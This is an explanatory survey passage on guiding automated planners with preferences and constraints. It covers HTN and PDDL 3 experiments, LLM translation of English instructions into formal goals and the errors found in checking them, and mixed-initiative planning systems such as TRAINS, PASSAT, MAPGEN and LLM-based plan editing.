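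If the penalties simply add up and the planner searches all the remaining options, the last plan it returns is the best one the methods allow, but there are usually too many options to search them all. Within an hour per problem, the planner found the best plan, or tied for it, on 71 of 81 problems. The two strongest planners from the preference tracks of the 2006 competition did so on 21 and 13. The comparison favours the HTN planner because its methods contain human knowledge about how to solve the problems, and because Sohrabi and colleagues designed 41 of the problems.

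Methods also limit which preferences a planner can satisfy. For an earlier test in *HTN Planning with Quantitative Preferences via Heuristic Search*, Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith had to remove some of the competition's preferences because the methods could never satisfy them. For instance, if a rover's goal was to collect rock from one place, no method would make it collect rock anywhere else, however high the penalty for not doing so.

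The same paper shows how easily people misread these formulas. It lists two "sometime-before" preferences and correctly explains the first as reserving a hotel before arranging transport. It explains the second as arranging transport before accommodation, but the formula requires the reverse, so a planner that followed it would do the opposite of what the paper describes.

The same group and other researchers have tried different notations. *On Planning with Preferences in HTN* (2009) uses ranked preferences instead of penalties, and *HDDL 2.1* (2023) proposes adding PDDL 3's conditions to a common language for HTN planning.

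### Testing people's strategies

Kim, Banks and Shah (2017), in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, tested whether ordinary people's ideas could improve a planner's results. They gave each of 36 participants, mostly students, two problems from past planning competitions, one about planes carrying passengers between cities and the other about satellites photographing objects in space. The problems had three levels of complexity, with 12 participants at each. The simplest involved only true-or-false facts, the numeric ones added quantities such as fuel, and the temporal ones added actions that take time and can overlap.

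Participants had 30 minutes per problem to write down a strategy and a plan, with a prize for the lowest-cost plans. Two experimenters translated the strategies into PDDL 3 by hand, taking about three minutes for each, and managed to encode 53 of the 72. The penalty for ignoring a strategy was 20 percent of the problem's estimated cost. A planner then had 30 minutes to solve each problem with the strategy, and Kim and colleagues compared the result with the plan it found without the strategy. They left the penalties out of the comparison, so following a strategy earned no credit in itself. *LexiCon* (2025) now tests how well language models plan under conditions like those in PDDL 3, stated in English.

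| Problem | Strategies encoded | Cost, planner alone | Average cost with strategies | Average cost of people's plans | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes, simple | 7 | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 | 1.7% |
| Planes, numeric | 11 | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 | 13.0% |
| Planes, temporal | 7 | 806 | 707 | 656 | 11.5% |
| Satellites, simple | 10 | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 | −2.5% |
| Satellites, numeric | 9 | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 | 15.9% |
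| Satellites, temporal | 9 | 51 | 46 | 40.3 | 9.8% |

Kim and colleagues report an average gain of 12.6 percent. That figure matches the average over the four numeric and temporal problems, where the savings were statistically significant. The average over all six problems is about 8.2 percent.

The participants produced better plans than the planner on five of the six problems, often by a wide margin, although they were seeing the problems for the first time. Giving the planner their strategies closed only part of the gap. On the numeric plane problem, where people's plans cost less than half as much as the planner's, the strategies closed 23 percent of the gap, and on the numeric satellite problem they closed 76 percent. The strategies also made the planner's plans more like the participants' own, though on five of the six problems the new plans still contained fewer than half of the participants'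 actions.

Some of the loss occurred in translation. Of the 72 strategies, the experimenters could not encode 19 because they were too vague. One was "try to make all trips continuous", and they could not tell what "continuous" meant in the model. Another 15 required new variables. For example, a participant wanted fewer than five instrument calibrations, but the satellite model didn't count them. The experimenters could express the remaining 38 with the model's existing variables. In an ordinary application, the people who wrote the other 34 would have needed to rephrase them or find someone to change the model.

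Even a successful translation could lose part of what a participant meant. One participant wanted to use plane 1 "as much as possible", which was encoded as a preference that no passenger should ever be in another plane. Once a passenger has flown on plane 2, that passenger's later flights on it add no further penalty, so the preference no longer favors going back to plane 1. Thirteen strategies, such as making fewer flights, became extra terms in the objective, each with a weight of 1. On a problem where plans have objective values in the thousands, one point per flight would make almost no difference.

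The experiment is better evidence that strategies help planners than that strategies give people control. Kim and colleagues measured costs and similarity to people's plans, but did not report how many of the plans followed the strategies. They also did not test irrelevant preferences, which would have shown whether some of the cost reduction came from disturbing the search.

Kim and colleagues varied the penalty from 1 to 50 percent of the problem's cost, and the plans barely changed. Their explanation is that nearly all the strategies were helpful, so the planner adopted them even at 1 percent. This is expected when a preference agrees with the objective. If the lowest-cost plan had also visited the castle first, any penalty would have produced that plan. They also made up some impossible strategies, which the planners rejected at every penalty.

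Penalties matter most when a request can be met but raises the plan's cost, and the study provides little evidence about that case. The closest example is the simple satellite problem, where the planner's own plan was already the cheapest possible. Four of the ten strategies left its cost unchanged and six raised it. The cost may have risen because the planner followed those six strategies, or because the extra conditions made a good plan harder to find. To find out which, researchers could give a planner requests known to raise the plan's cost, such as using plane 1 when plane 2 is closer, and count how often it follows them at each penalty.

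## Giving guidance in ordinary language

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants wrote their strategies in English and two experimenters translated them into PDDL 3. An LLM can now do this translation in seconds, or write the plan directly. Either way, someone with no training in planning can type an instruction and get a plan.

### Two routes from a sentence to a plan

On the first route, the LLM only translates the instruction into a formal version, which may be a goal, a constraint or a change to the domain model. A conventional planner then searches for a plan that satisfies it. If the planner is sound, every plan it returns satisfies the formal version, and some planners can also prove that no such plan exists. Neither guarantee covers the translation. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of this work, finds that LLMs can produce files that a planner can read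 and solve, but that it remains uncertain whether those files match people's goals.

On the second route, the instruction goes into the prompt and the LLM writes the plan. The LLM can act on wishes that are hard to formalise, such as "keep the afternoon relaxed", but the plan comes with no guarantee. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) considers this a particular problem in factories, where plans must respect exact logical and numerical limits.

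A program can check the finished plan, as Corrêa and colleagues did, but checking it against an instruction requires a formal version of that instruction. This brings back the translation step that the second route seemed to avoid. *VeriPlan* (2025) checks LLM-written plans against the user's rules with a model checker, a program that tests whether a system obeys a formal rule. *U-Define* (2026) proposes formal verification for hard constraints and an LLM's judgement for soft ones, so only the hard constraints get a guarantee.

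### Following one instruction

In an example from *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025), a player starts in a kitchen, with a pantry to the east and a corridor to the west, and has to take a coin from the pantry. The obvious plan is to go east and take the coin. The user then adds, "You must visit the corridor before the pantry."

An LLM could translate this into PDDL 3 as

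`(sometime-before (at pantry) (at corridor))`

A syntax checker tests whether the brackets match and whether the model contains everything the formula refers to. If it finds an error, the program sends the error message back to the LLM for another attempt. The planner then finds a plan with four actions: west to the corridor, east to the kitchen, east to the pantry, take the coin. A separate validation program replays the plan from the initial state and checks every precondition, the constraint and the goal.

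Now suppose the LLM swaps the two rooms:

`(sometime-before (at corridor) (at pantry))`

The syntax is still correct. The planner goes straight to the pantry and takes the coin. This plan never enters the corridor, so it satisfies the formula, and the validation program accepts it. These checks compare the formula with the domain model or the plan with the formula, but none compares the formula with the sentence.

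*VerifyLLM* (2025), a paper on checking robots' plans before they run, contains a similar error in its own example. The instruction is "Heat water, add tea, serve", and the translation is

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

where F means "at some point". The formula requires all three steps but in no particular order, so a robot could serve the cup, add the tea and then heat the water. The program sends a formula back to the LLM only if the syntax is wrong, and here it is correct. To keep the order, the formula needs "until", written U:

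(¬add_tea U heat_water) ∧ (¬serve U add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

Sometimes an English instruction has two reasonable translations with different meanings. For the instruction about the corridor, Huang and colleagues' recommended LTL pattern gives "(not pantry) until corridor". In LTL, "until" requires its second condition to come true eventually, so the player has to visit the corridor. Their PDDL version adds a precondition that blocks the pantry until the player has been to the corridor, but it doesn't require a visit to either room. The two versions allow the same plan when the coin is in the pantry. If the coin were in the kitchen, the player would still have to visit the corridor under the LTL version, but could pick up the coin and stop under the PDDL version.

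### Valid files that describe the wrong problem

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured how much such checks can miss. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a domain model, an English description of a problem, and up to three attempts to write the objects, initial state and goal in PDDL. Their program accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain model, led to a valid plan, and passed a check by a "critic", a second LLM call that compared the file with the description.

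On 60 problems involving numbers or durations, with one worked example in the prompt, the program accepted 73 percent of the files, but only 7 percent matched the reference file, even allowing for different object names. Counting every mismatch as an error exaggerates the error rate, because two different files can both be faithful to the description. But the most common faults included incomplete initial states and missing objectives, which can change the plan without causing an error message. In runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the program also accepted files often, but they matched the reference less reliably.

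Rosa and colleagues also compared 24 files with the English descriptions by hand. Three of the 12 files the critic had accepted were unfaithful, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful. The sample is small, but it suggests that the critic was a poor substitute for a person who knows what the description means. False rejections can also do damage, because the program then has the LLM repair a file that was already right. In one set of 60 problems, from domains about moving goods and operating satellites, the share of files matching the reference fell from 67 percent to 57 percent after repairs.

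### Comparing the two routes

Huang and colleagues tested both routes on the same tasks. They wrote 100 constraints for a block-stacking domain and 100 for the coin domain, averaging about 16 words each. One example is "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." Others change the initial state or the goal, or set a condition for the whole plan, such as a limit on the height of a stack. They paired each constraint with one problem. One further set used 50 blocks per problem, and another replaced all meaningful names with placeholders such as "object1".

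Seven LLMs, counting two modes of one LLM separately, wrote either a plan or formal code for a solver. In both cases, a validation program tested the plan against a correct, human-written model that included the constraint. These are the percentages of correct results for two of the LLMs, without and then with the added constraint. In the last column, the LLM first wrote PDDL without the constraint and then edited it.

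| Tasks | LLM | LLM writes the plan | LLM writes PDDL, planner solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Gemini 3 Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 74 |
| Blocks | DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 75 → 42 |
| Coin | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 → 57 | 88 → 57 |
| Coin | DeepSeek-R1 | 89 → 49 | 62 → 39 |
| 50 blocks | Gemini 3 Flash | 97 → 42 | 71 → 43 |
| 50 blocks | DeepSeek-R1 | 44 → 31 | 41 → 19 |
| Blocks, names replaced | Gemini 3 Flash | 88 → 25 | 100 → 55 |
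| Blocks, names replaced | DeepSeek-R1 | 24 → 15 | 82 → 23 |

Adding one sentence that stated a constraint made LLMs succeed much less often, both when they wrote the plan themselves and when they wrote PDDL for a planner to solve. Huang and colleagues conclude that LLMs do better overall when they write the plan themselves. That holds for most of the models on the ordinary tasks, but not for the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash. With constraints, Gemini 3 Flash did better using PDDL on the ordinary blocks tasks, and more than twice as well using PDDL when the names were replaced. The two methods did about equally well on the other two sets of tasks.

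The test also made the translation route harder than it would be in many real applications. The LLM was given only the names and parameters of the actions and had to write the rest of the domain model from an English description, so its score reflects mistakes in the rest of the model as well as in the constraint. Gemini got 60 percent on the constrained block tasks when it wrote everything at once, and 74 percent when it wrote the model first and then edited it. This suggests that it helps to handle the instruction as a separate step, as the LLM would if the domain model already existed.

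The LTL results show more directly that the added sentence caused the difficulty. On the coin tasks, DeepSeek-R1's formulas for the rooms, the moves and the goal produced a correct plan every time. When the constraint was translated in a separate request and added to those formulas, the score fell to 44 percent. Some of this drop may have another cause, because Huang and colleagues allowed constraints that make a problem unsolvable and don't explain how they scored those cases.

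PDDL 3 was designed for such constraints, but the LLMs usually did worse with it than with ordinary PDDL, mainly because they made more syntax errors. Huang and colleagues suspect that the LLMs had seen little PDDL 3 in training. Syntax errors are the easiest to fix. When Gemini could revise its code after an error message, its PDDL 3 score on the constrained block tasks rose from 61 to 74 percent, close to the 76 it reached with ordinary PDDL. Across the LLMs, most errors that remained after revision were errors of meaning.

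### Translating goals for game testers

Translation works much better when the domain model already exists and the LLM writes only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, studied this for video game testing, where planners find ways to reach the situations that testers want to check. One domain model can serve hundreds of tests, and a program can read the initial state from the game, so the tester only needs to supply the goal.

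Employees of a planning company wrote 90 goals for eight domains, four from planning competitions and four based on games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain models. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the domain model. The prompt contained the domain model, a list of objects, the goal, and an instruction for the LLM to explain briefly if the goal could not be expressed.

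| LLM | Correct | Average seconds | Wrote a formula for an inexpressible goal | Refused an expressible goal | Invalid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 15.8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 8.3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 11.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 4.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 1.6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

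The percentages imply 33 errors across the six LLMs. In 18 of them, the LLM wrote a formula for a goal that the planning model couldn't express. Another five or so don't appear in the table's error columns and were presumably valid formulas with the wrong meaning. So about 70 percent of the errors gave the planner a usable goal that the tester hadn't intended. The nine refusals were less harmful because the tester could see them and rephrase.

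One goal that could not be expressed was to harvest 10,000 resources within 20 minutes of play. If an LLM translates only the part about resources, the planner will find a plan and the tester may believe that the game has passed a timed test. With early versions of the prompt, the LLM often wrote formulas for goals that could not be expressed. Balyo and colleagues reduced the problem by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express, such as a missing predicate or an ambiguous word.

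Even a translation that counts as correct can omit part of the request. The list of expressible goals includes "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible", but the LLM was asked only for a goal condition, which can specify the 40,000 resources but not the speed. A tester would have to know PDDL to realise that "as fast as possible" belongs in the objective.

The high scores also depend on the kind of request. Every expressible goal described something to achieve by the end of the plan, and some were already close to PDDL, specifying which numbered car to park at which numbered kerb. Huang and colleagues' results show that conditions on what happens during the plan are harder.

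### Confirming the instruction in English

In *An LLM-powered Collaborative Task Planning Framework*, Favier, La and colleagues (2025) try to catch misunderstandings before the planner starts. Their work continues that of Kim and colleagues, and Julie Shah co-wrote both papers.

The user types a constraint, and the LLM rewrites it as a list of simpler, more explicit constraints, still in English, with a short explanation of its choices. The user can correct this list in ordinary language. The LLM then translates each constraint into a PDDL 3 formula, and a program checks the syntax. A different LLM translates the formulas back into English so that the user can compare them with the original request without reading PDDL. The planner then solves the problem, and the user watches a simulation of the plan. The user can add, delete, enable or disable constraints and plan again.

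The first step could catch mistakes like the one about using plane 1 "as much as possible" in the earlier experiment. If the program showed the participant "no passenger is ever in plane 2", the participant could object that plane 2 is fine when plane 1 is full. Without that step, the mistake would matter more than it did in the experiment, because Favier and colleagues use hard constraints instead of preferences. The planner could never put a passenger in plane 2.

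The program expresses requests as hard constraints so that users can explore particular alternatives and keep the planner away from poor ones. This could save time when an emergency team needs a plan in minutes. However, a constraint can also make the problem harder or impossible to solve, and the program can't express a request if the domain model lacks the necessary facts.

The paper describes a demonstration and reports no measurements, so it is unknown how often users notice a wrong item in the list, or whether the extra steps lead to better plans. Checking the list also can't catch every error, because users confirm English sentences and the LLM can still make a mistake when it turns one into a formula. Users can catch that mistake only through the translation back into English or the simulation.

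### Turning the formula back into English

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how well back-translation detects errors when an LLM makes the comparison. GPT-5.2 turned each formula back into English without seeing the original instruction, and GPT-5.4 rated how well this English version matched the original in logic, timing and overall meaning. As a second test, the program translated each instruction five times and checked how many of the formulas were equivalent.

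Each result below is the chance that a wrong translation looks more suspicious than a correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. Signal temporal logic adds numerical values and time limits to LTL, and SpaTiaL adds spatial relations.

| | Signal temporal logic | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of translations that were wrong | About 48% | About 15% |
| Back-translation | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Repeated translation | 0.66 | 0.87 |
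| Both combined | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| LLM compares the formula with the instruction directly | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Back-translation worked well for one language and only a little better than guessing for the other. It was also no better than asking an LLM to compare the formula with the instruction directly. If back-translation has a special benefit, it must be for people, who can read the English but not the formula.

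Translating an instruction repeatedly can reveal where the LLM is inconsistent, but it can't detect a mistake the LLM makes every time. For signal temporal logic, 37.5 percent of the translations that came out the same every time were wrong. Some errors may be impossible to detect from the text alone, since 114 instructions in the test data appear with conflicting "correct" formulas.

Wang and colleagues use the combined score to decide when to withhold a formula. They set the threshold so that, on average, accepted wrong formulas make up at most 10 percent of all instructions. The program then accepted 89 percent of the SpaTiaL formulas but only 35 percent of those in signal temporal logic. For LTL, where at least half of the translations were wrong, it accepted none. Because the limit is a share of all instructions, the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than 10 percent. For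 signal temporal logic, it could be as high as about 29 percent.

It is also uncertain how much an English version helps people. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to judge whether rules in signal temporal logic guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. The participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They were right 45 percent of the time, and the format made no significant difference. Half of the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 percent.

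Participants tended to approve the rules. They did well on valid rules but were usually wrong about rules that allowed the team to lose, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. This task is harder than confirming one's own instruction, because it requires imagining every plan that the rules allow. The English text was also translated symbol by symbol. An LLM could improve on it, but if people lean toward approval, a fluent paraphrase could make a wrong formula easier to accept. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) looks at two other aids: explanations that link each phrase of a request to part of the formula, and pictures that show the formula as a timeline.

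### A formula the person cannot read

Translation by LLM lets people guide a planner without knowing the details of its model. Myers's traveller needed to know which features the metatheory contained, and users of Sohrabi and colleagues' planner had to list every method that involved a flight. An LLM with access to the domain model can look for those methods when someone types "don't fly". Balyo and colleagues' results show that people who have never seen the model can already give goals this way with few errors.

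People also make mistakes when they translate English into LTL. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and both groups made errors most often in this kind of translation. The study began after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL in a talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Reading a formula was easier than writing one, so an expert who reviews an LLM's formula has an easier task than one who writes it.

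Most people who would benefit from typing instructions have no such expert. The planner will enforce the formula exactly, but the person who gave the instruction can't read it. This can make the first route more misleading than the second. When an LLM writes the plan itself, the user has an obvious reason to check the result. A sound planner guarantees that its plan satisfies the formula, and users can easily mistake this for a guarantee that the plan follows their instruction.

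The plan is often the best evidence of a mistranslation. A player who asked to visit the corridor first will notice a plan that goes straight to the pantry. But a correct plan doesn't prove that the formula is correct. If the LLM drops the order and requires only that the player visit both rooms, the plan will still look right in a house where the shortest way to the pantry runs through the corridor. The error may appear only when someone reuses the formula in another house. Asking the planner for several different plans under the same formula makes the error easier to find, because one of them may reach the pantry by another door.

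## Working with the planner and checking its plans

People are more likely to notice a mistranslated instruction if they help make the plan. In mixed-initiative planning, the person and the program share the decisions, and how they divide them determines what the person controls and how much is left to check at the end.

### Planning by conversation

In the 1990s, James Allen, George Ferguson and colleagues at the University of Rochester built TRAINS, a program that plans train routes in conversation with its user. In the 1995 version, the user sees a map of cities and railway lines and has to get several engines to their destinations. The user asks for a route by speaking or typing, the program draws one on the map, and the user accepts it, changes part of it or asks for another. The program also has information that the user lacks at first, such as which cities are congested.

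Conversation makes small corrections easy. Once a route is on the map, the user can just say "go through Cincinnati instead," because TRAINS keeps track of the route under discussion. The user decides where the engines should go and whether a route is good enough. But TRAINS is weak evidence that conversation leads to better plans, because its builders limited the route planner so that users would have something to discuss with it.

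TRIPS, its successor, handled harder problems. In one scenario, the user must evacuate an island by truck and helicopter before a hurricane arrives. The program works out routes and timings. The user can ask how long a plan will take, or try sending a helicopter instead of a truck and then go back to the earlier plan. The user still sets the goals and chooses between the options, but relies on the program to work out their consequences.

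### Completing a person's sketch

A commander planning a hostage rescue may be sure of a few steps and want help with the rest. *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, by Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, describes a program for such users. It has templates, which are HTN methods that record standard procedures or past plans. For each task, the user can apply a template, write the subtasks by hand, sketch a solution or drop the task. An agenda lists the tasks, variables and constraints that still need attention. An automatic planner is available for tasks the user would rather not work out.

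Unlike an ordinary HTN planner, PASSAT treats its templates as guidelines, so a traveller could choose to walk the 8 kilometres to the park despite the walking method's limit. The program would flag the broken constraint, and the traveller could tell it to ignore the problem. Myers and colleagues give three reasons a user might override a constraint: they may have newer information, know that the constraint is too strict for the situation, or want to see what would happen.

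A plan sketch is a set of tasks that can come from any level of the plan, some of them only partly specified. For example, a commander might enter "set up an observation post near the town hall" and "leave by helicopter from the stadium". The program searches its templates for plans that contain both tasks. It might find that the observation post belongs to a reconnaissance operation, which requires a team to get into the city first, and add those tasks to the plan. If the sketch can be expanded in several ways, the commander picks one.

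Some sketches have no legal completion. Suppose the model doesn't list the stadium as a landing site. A standard planner would report failure, but PASSAT identifies the problem and proposes repairs, which here might be a different landing site or an exception to the rule, and the commander chooses one. The program handles broken advice similarly. If a plan breaks the instruction "Don't use more than 3 landing zones", the program notifies the user and adds the violation to the agenda, and the user can drop the instruction.

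The user makes all the important decisions, including whether a constraint matters, so the planner offers less protection against mistakes. Once a user has overridden a constraint, the plan is only as sound as that user's judgement. If the helicopter really can't land at the stadium, the program won't repeat its warning.

### Timelines and plays

From 2004, NASA staff used a program called MAPGEN to plan the Mars rovers' days. They could ask it to schedule all the scientists' requests or only a few, and could drag an activity along the timeline themselves. When they moved one, the program shifted others as little as possible to keep the plan within the rules. People decided which requests mattered most, which to leave out and when the plan was ready to send.

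*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (2005), by John Bresina and colleagues, who had developed the program, describes some of its shortcomings. The program couldn't explain why an activity didn't fit or couldn't be moved any further. It also enforced its constraints all the time, so staff couldn't break one temporarily while rearranging the day's plan. When it scheduled everything at once, staff found the resulting plan hard to follow, so they preferred to add activities a few at a time.

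The developers' account isn't a measured comparison, but it draws on work with a real rover and a daily deadline. It suggests that the staff had more automation than they wanted. A complete schedule was of little use to them if they couldn't see the reasons for it, because they had to defend it to the scientists whose requests it left out.

Christopher Miller and colleagues designed their Playbook for people who have less time to plan. Its plays are templates for common tasks of unmanned vehicles, such as searching an area. The operator calls a play by name, as a sports team does, and can settle some details, such as which vehicle to use. The planner fills in the rest. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012), in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, say that this worked in experiments but may be too limiting in an uncertain mission, because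 operators can choose only from plays written in advance.

### Summaries and comparisons from the metatheory

Someone who hasn't built a plan step by step needs another way to find out what is in it. In *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison*, Myers (2005) used the metatheory, which she had designed for giving advice, to describe finished plans. She tried this in PASSAT's special operations domain, which has over 100 tasks, over 50 templates, and a metatheory with 12 task features, 13 template features and over 75 roles.

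Task features record what kinds of activity a plan contains, such as reconnaissance or refuelling. Template features rate the approach as low, medium or high on qualities such as speed and risk of casualties. A plan uses many templates, so the program has to combine their ratings into one. For a set V of ratings, the rule is

Avg(V) = θ( Σ θ⁻¹(v) / |V| ), summing over the ratings v in V

Here θ⁻¹ turns low, medium and high into 0, 0.5 and 1, and θ turns the average back into a word.

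An average suits some qualities better than others. Suppose a plan has four steps with a low risk of casualties and one with a high risk. The average is 0.2, so if θ maps it to the nearest word, the summary describes the whole plan as low risk. A commander would want to know about the high-risk step. Reporting the highest rating next to the average would solve this with almost no extra work.

The test problem was to rescue hostages from a town hall in Mogadishu, using forces based at Riyadh airport. The person who had written the domain model created nine plans for it. These are some of the differences the program found between two of them, called medium-plan-a and medium-plan-b:

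| | medium-plan-a | medium-plan-b |
|---|---|---|
| Activity missing from the other plan | Refuelling | Suppressing enemy air defences |
| Reconnaissance | Satellite | Ground team |
| Force fatigue | High | Medium |
| Force integrity | High | Medium |
| Durability | Medium | Low |
| Transport in | Helicopter | Commercial flight and helicopter |
| Transport out | Helicopter | Commercial flight and helicopter |

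Myers argues that a user could quickly grasp the main differences from such a comparison, and the first two rows support this. The choice between a satellite and a ground team affects what the commander will learn and would be easy to miss in a list of about 50 tasks.

The last two rows are stranger because medium-plan-b has the assault team take a commercial flight to the town hall, storm the building and leave on another commercial flight. No airliner can land there. The summary groups these flights with the helicopters as "air assets", a grouping Myers singles out as particularly useful. The program compares labels and cannot detect an absurd plan, though a person who read the tasks in order would probably notice the problem at once.

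Myers also defined a distance between plans, with separate parts for task features, template features and roles. The two medium plans have eight task features between them and differ on two, so the task part is 2/8, or 0.25. The parts for template features and roles are 0.14 and 0.53, and the average of all three is 0.31. Variants of the same basic plan were generally less than 0.31 apart.

For two pairs of variants, both feature distances were exactly zero, although the author had changed the type of rescue force in one pair and the style of diversion in the other. Only the roles revealed these changes. But a list of roles also contains differences that don't matter, such as which of two equally capable teams makes the assault. Myers points out that such lists become less useful as plans grow, because the same role appears in unrelated parts of the plan.

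The expert who wrote the nine plans had no part in the research on summaries, so nobody tailored the plans to the method. The demonstration on these test plans shows that the labels can recover most of the differences the expert put in. But the paper reports no trial with users, so it is untested whether the labels would help a commander understand the plans better or choose a better one.

### Changing the objective during a mission

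Clare and colleagues tested their ideas on thirty people, mostly students, who each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. A scheduler assigned the tasks and proposed a new schedule whenever it found one at least 5 percent better than the current one. Participants could accept the new schedule, reject it or ask for changes.

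The scheduler could plan for five objectives: area covered, search tasks completed, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel saved. A third of the participants had a scheduler with a fixed objective. Another third could give priority to one of the five at a time, and the rest could choose any combination. A chosen objective got a weight of 1 and the others 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets got 0 unless the operator chose it. Each person flew two 20-minute missions, and in one the orders changed every five minutes.

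Over the whole mission, the groups did not differ significantly in area searched, targets found and tracked, or hostile targets destroyed. People who could choose only one objective found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the top priority. But three of them destroyed a hostile target while the orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. A launch required both the objective of destroying hostile targets and the operator's approval, so the scheduler could not have caused these violations by itself.

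The single-objective group also changed the objective more than twice as often, 28.3 times against 12.4 for people who could combine objectives. Clare and colleagues think this switching made errors more likely. That seems plausible, since someone told to both track targets and save fuel has to keep alternating between the two if they can select only one at a time.

Being able to combine objectives seemed to help people keep track of the mission. Those who could do so correctly reclassified unknown targets more often than people with the fixed scheduler, and they answered messages faster at two points in the changing mission, with no higher workload. They also rated their performance and confidence highest, though they had not performed measurably better. They were no more satisfied with the plans, and one wrote of the scheduler, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

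Other experiments also found little effect on performance. *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (2010) compared three ways for people and a planner to share a military planning task, and none was clearly best across its measures. Cummings and Bruni recommend choosing according to what matters in the application, such as workload or overall performance. Clare and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people ranked the criteria for a search program and then adjusted its solution. They did no better than people who worked more manually, but they needed significantly fewer steps.

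Whether people use an automated aid also depends on the situation. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed how 16 people matched missiles to missions within five minutes. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities with 90 seconds left. This doubled the odds that people would use the automatic matching tool but did not significantly change their overall performance. Several said afterwards that they should have used the tool but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use it because the instructions had described its solutions as probably not optimal. The participant who did best under pressure accepted the tool's solution as good enough and then changed a pair of missiles by hand.

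### Revising a plan written by an LLM

People can rewrite any part of an LLM planner's plan themselves or ask the LLM to do it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a program built to compare these options. An LLM divides a question into steps and assigns each to a specialised agent, such as one that searches the web or does arithmetic. The user sees the steps as boxes joined by arrows. For one test question, the agents have to identify two basketball players and then find the distance between their birthplaces.

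Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory each used two versions of the program. The basic version let them edit boxes and arrows by hand or send the LLM a comment about the whole plan. The advanced version also let them comment on a selected part and have the LLM merge or split steps. They answered four questions with each version, starting from plans that could contain errors.

| | Basic version | Advanced version |
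|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Essential steps in the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per question | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Separate operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Mental effort of editing directly, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Mental effort of commenting, out of 7 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The advanced tools made the work feel easier, but nothing suggests that they improved the results. The percentages correspond to 37 and 33 correct answers out of 52. That gap could easily be due to chance, and He and colleagues did not rely on significance tests with so few people. Both versions produced plans with nearly all the essential steps, yet about a third of the answers were wrong. People therefore had to check the agents' results as well as the plan.

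Participants checked the LLM's work less as the session went on. Early on, they recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. They also came to trust the LLM's merging and splitting, rating it 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for LLM answers in general before the study. The two ratings come from different questions, so the rise is hard to interpret. The decline in checking is a problem for any method that relies on people to catch errors.

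Participants felt that direct edits matched their intentions better than comments did. One compared commenting on the whole plan to "rolling a dice", because the LLM might change parts that were already right. He et al. tested how often this happens by damaging 200 good plans in 1,150 ways and asking an LLM to repair them from written feedback. For every type of repair, when the LLM rewrote the whole plan, it left an average of at least 97 percent of the other steps unchanged.

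When a user comments on a selected part of a plan, the other steps stay unchanged, but the repairs were worse. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plans gave the right answer 84 percent of the time when the LLM rewrote the whole plan and 55 percent when it rewrote only the selected part. For repairs that required a new step, the figures were 86 and 13 percent. The LLM was given only the selected part, so it had to add a step without information about what the rest of the plan was for. Giving it the whole plan raised the success rate for these repairs from 13 to 38 percent.

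### Asking why goals conflict

MAPGEN couldn't explain why an activity didn't fit. Later planners can do this by finding which goals are incompatible. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so no plan includes both.

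The planner computes two kinds of set. A minimal unsolvable subset, or conflict, is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. Here the only conflict is {dinner, match}. A minimal correction set is a set of goals to give up so that a plan can achieve all the others, where giving up only some of the set would not be enough. Here the parent can give up either dinner or the match.

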